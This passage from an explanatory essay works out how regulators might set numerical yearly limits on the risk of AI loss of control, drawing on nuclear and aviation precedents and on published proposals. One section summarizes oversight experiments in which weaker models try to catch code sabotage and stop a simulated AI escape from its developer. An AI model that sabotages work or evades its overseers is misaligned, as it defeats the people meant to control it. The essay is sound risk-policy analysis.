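- in one year, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000
- in ten years, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Each developer could truthfully describe its own risk as tiny while the industry had a 1% chance of an irrecoverable loss within a decade.

The developers' failures may not be independent. If all ten relied on the same monitoring software and could lose control only when it failed, the chance of any loss would be 1 in 10,000 a year, but all ten would lose control together. The expected number of losses would still be 0.001 a year. For a loss that can happen only once, the industry's risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, depending on how much the developers' failures overlap.

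Developers are also unlikely to be equally safe. If nine developers each had an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and a tenth had a risk of 1 in 100, the total would be about 1.1% a year. Halving the risk at the first nine would cut the total by only about 4%, so a regulator could reduce it far more by finding the tenth and lowering its risk.

Limits for different causes add up in the same way. According to Koessler and colleagues, American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is close to their sum. If an AI regulator set a limit of 1 in 100,000 each for misaligned deployments, breakouts during training or testing, and malfunctions, it would permit 3 in 100,000 overall.

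Dividing an industry limit of 1 in 100,000 a year equally among ten developers gives each a limit of 1 in a million. If ten more companies enter, the regulator has to halve every share or let the total double. The problem would not arise with only one developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government brought the development of human-level AI under its direct control. It proposes that the project's board set acceptable levels of risk, perhaps with a lower tolerance for irreversible loss of control than for concentration of power, but does not suggest figures.

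### Deriving a limit

The nuclear method starts with the catastrophe and works backwards:

maximum frequency of loss = tolerated frequency of catastrophe ÷ probability of catastrophe, given a loss

If society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe per year, and one in ten losses of control leads to catastrophe, the industry-wide limit for loss of control is 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 per year. This limit depends heavily on the assumed one-in-ten chance that a loss of control leads to catastrophe.

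| Chance that a loss leads to catastrophe | Yearly limit for the industry | Share for each of ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The ten developers in the earlier example have a combined risk of 1 in 1,000, which would be 100 times the limit in the middle row and exactly the limit in the last row. The derivation of LERF has the same weak point, but the choice there was between 0.03 and about 0.01. The values for AI differ by a factor of almost 1,000, partly because the same definition covers both a takeover and a chess program that nobody can delete.

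Separate limits for different kinds of system would help. Suppose the regulator splits the tolerated one-in-a-million annual chance of mass harm equally between small models and highly capable ones. Given the earlier 0.1% and 50% chances that a loss of control causes mass harm, the limits would be one loss of control every 2,000 years for small models and one every million years for highly capable ones.

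The tolerated frequency of catastrophe also lacks a firm basis. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, possibly because they copied one another. That limit is poorly suited to extinction, because if everyone died in the same event, each person's risk would equal the probability of the event. The limit would then allow a one in a million chance each year of killing about 8 billion people.

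Regulators usually set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but the limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted frequency ranges from 1 in 1 million a year, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Extending the British limit to 8 billion deaths, in proportion to the number killed, gives about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nobody could show that an AI developer met such a limit, and regulators did not design these rules for extinction.

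In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell starts instead from a reactor accident. He reasons that if 1 in 10 million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion. His meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's guideline for core damage. The same reasoning applied to the NRC's figure would give an acceptable chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million.

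Russell also says that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000. When Carlsmith's estimates are converted to yearly risks, that is close to his original one but less than half his later one.

Another approach is to weigh the risk against the benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue to calculate aviation's benefit per death caused, then applied that ratio to shipping. They point out that AI companies' revenue might not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. The ratio also comes from accidents that society survives, so it offers little guidance on extinction.

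### Published limits and estimates

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct proposal for a limit. It proposes requiring developers to show regulators that each major risk is below a set threshold, and gives 1 in 100,000 purely as an example for "widespread loss of control". This matches the figure derived above only by coincidence, because it was not derived from a tolerated rate of catastrophe.

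They also give no period or denominator. If 1 in 100,000 is the whole industry's yearly limit, it is as strict as the derived limit. If it applies to each of ten developers, the industry's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. If it applies to each new model over its lifetime and developers release 100 a year, the industry's total eventually reaches 1 in 1,000 a year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that no developer stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a threshold for harm from misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and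 gave no acceptance criteria for them. Some policies have changed since, including Anthropic's, but no developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical limit on loss of control.

Research in 2026 has made more progress on misuse. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) convert companies' differing thresholds for cyberattacks into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They assume the success rates and several other inputs for illustration. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number.

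Anterola and colleagues do not set a separate threshold for loss of control. They treat it as one of several dangers that automated AI research could make worse, and base their threshold for such research on the pace of AI progress rather than expected harm. Their formula for cyberattacks would be hard to apply to a permanent takeover, because nobody can put a credible finite value on the harm. An analyst could still use the formula's first two factors, the number of attempts and their chance of success, to estimate a frequency.

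Experiments can supply part of such an estimate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games. Depending on the game, the supervisor had to identify a hidden killer among the players, judge a debate, find sabotage in computer code, or stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer. They rated the models with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead is expected to win about 10 of 11 games. They then calculated how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap if each trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then became the next supervisor. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

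These are probabilities per contest, so they cannot be compared directly with a yearly limit. Suppose a developer relies on this kind of supervision for one dangerous model a year, and supervision fails 48% of the time, as in the debate game. To stay within a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, its other safeguards could fail at most about once in 48,000 supervision failures. Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, so the simulated escape is particularly weak evidence about real ones.

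### Whether to set a number at all

Koessler and colleagues support numerical limits partly because a company that chooses its limit in advance cannot later decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Numerical limits also let a regulator hold different dangers to the same standard and leave developers free to find the cheapest way to comply.

However, developers then have a reason to produce low estimates. In a chain of five events, an assessor who lowered each probability by a third would cut the final estimate by 87%, even though each step might look reasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess different steps and having regulators check the results.

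Supporters of a prohibition object to tolerating the risk at all, because even a very low limit would let a few companies risk everyone's lives without giving most people a say. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that superhuman general-purpose AI would be "inherently uncontrollable" and that humanity should decide not to build it, while less powerful systems should face oversight in proportion to their danger. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks instead of managing them.

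A ban would not reduce the risk to zero, because someone might break it. If there were a 1% chance each year of a secret violation, and a 1% chance that the violation led to irrecoverable loss, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year. That is ten times the limit derived above, so supporters of a ban still need to estimate the risk to know whether enforcement is strong enough. But inspectors can look for a forbidden data centre much more easily than they can check a claim that a system's risk is below 1 in 100,000. This is a good argument for basing a ban on something visible, and *Keep the Future Human* proposes starting with oversight of computing.

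Regulators can combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all did this. Guarantees are harder to give for AI because developers do not fully understand the internal workings of the models they train, whereas engineers can give guarantees for a machine they designed part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. They leave policymakers to set the tolerable level of risk.

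A third group doubts that any number would mean much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a fast-changing field without a stable scientific consensus. The problem is worst for very small probabilities, because the chance that the analysis is wrong can be much larger than the risk it reports. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has missed something important and the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000. It would stay below 2 in 100,000 only if the chance of such an omission were less than about 1 in 1,000, and nobody could justify that much confidence in a model of AI accidents today.

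Computer simulations can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose an analyst adds up six causes of loss, each with a probability equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 3%. If the simulation picks the six values independently, high and low values tend to cancel out, and 90% of the totals fall between about 9.7% and 14.3%. If the experts who supplied the ranges all share the same bias, that range widens to 6.6% to 17.4%.

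Even so, a rough estimate can be enough to reject a system. If one expert puts a system's risk at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 10,000, both estimates are above a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, even though they differ by a factor of 100. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk even if it never estimates that risk, so refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the decision.

It is harder to decide what to do when an estimate could fall on either side of the limit. Wasil and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so an uncertain estimate would count against release. At a limit of 1 in 100,000, that rule would probably block release of the most capable systems for now, and a regulator who adopted it should say so. The limit would in effect be a ban that a developer could lift with good enough evidence. Russell's position is consistent with this, since he proposed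 a numerical limit and signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a softer rule until estimates improve. Companies would use risk limits mainly to decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and a model that exceeded a limit might require further tests or a regulator's permission instead of an automatic halt. They also describe the two-limit system that British nuclear regulators use. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, under the general British approach, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Two limits would suit AI better than one, because a rough estimate may show that a system exceeds the upper limit even when nobody can show that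 it is below the lower one.
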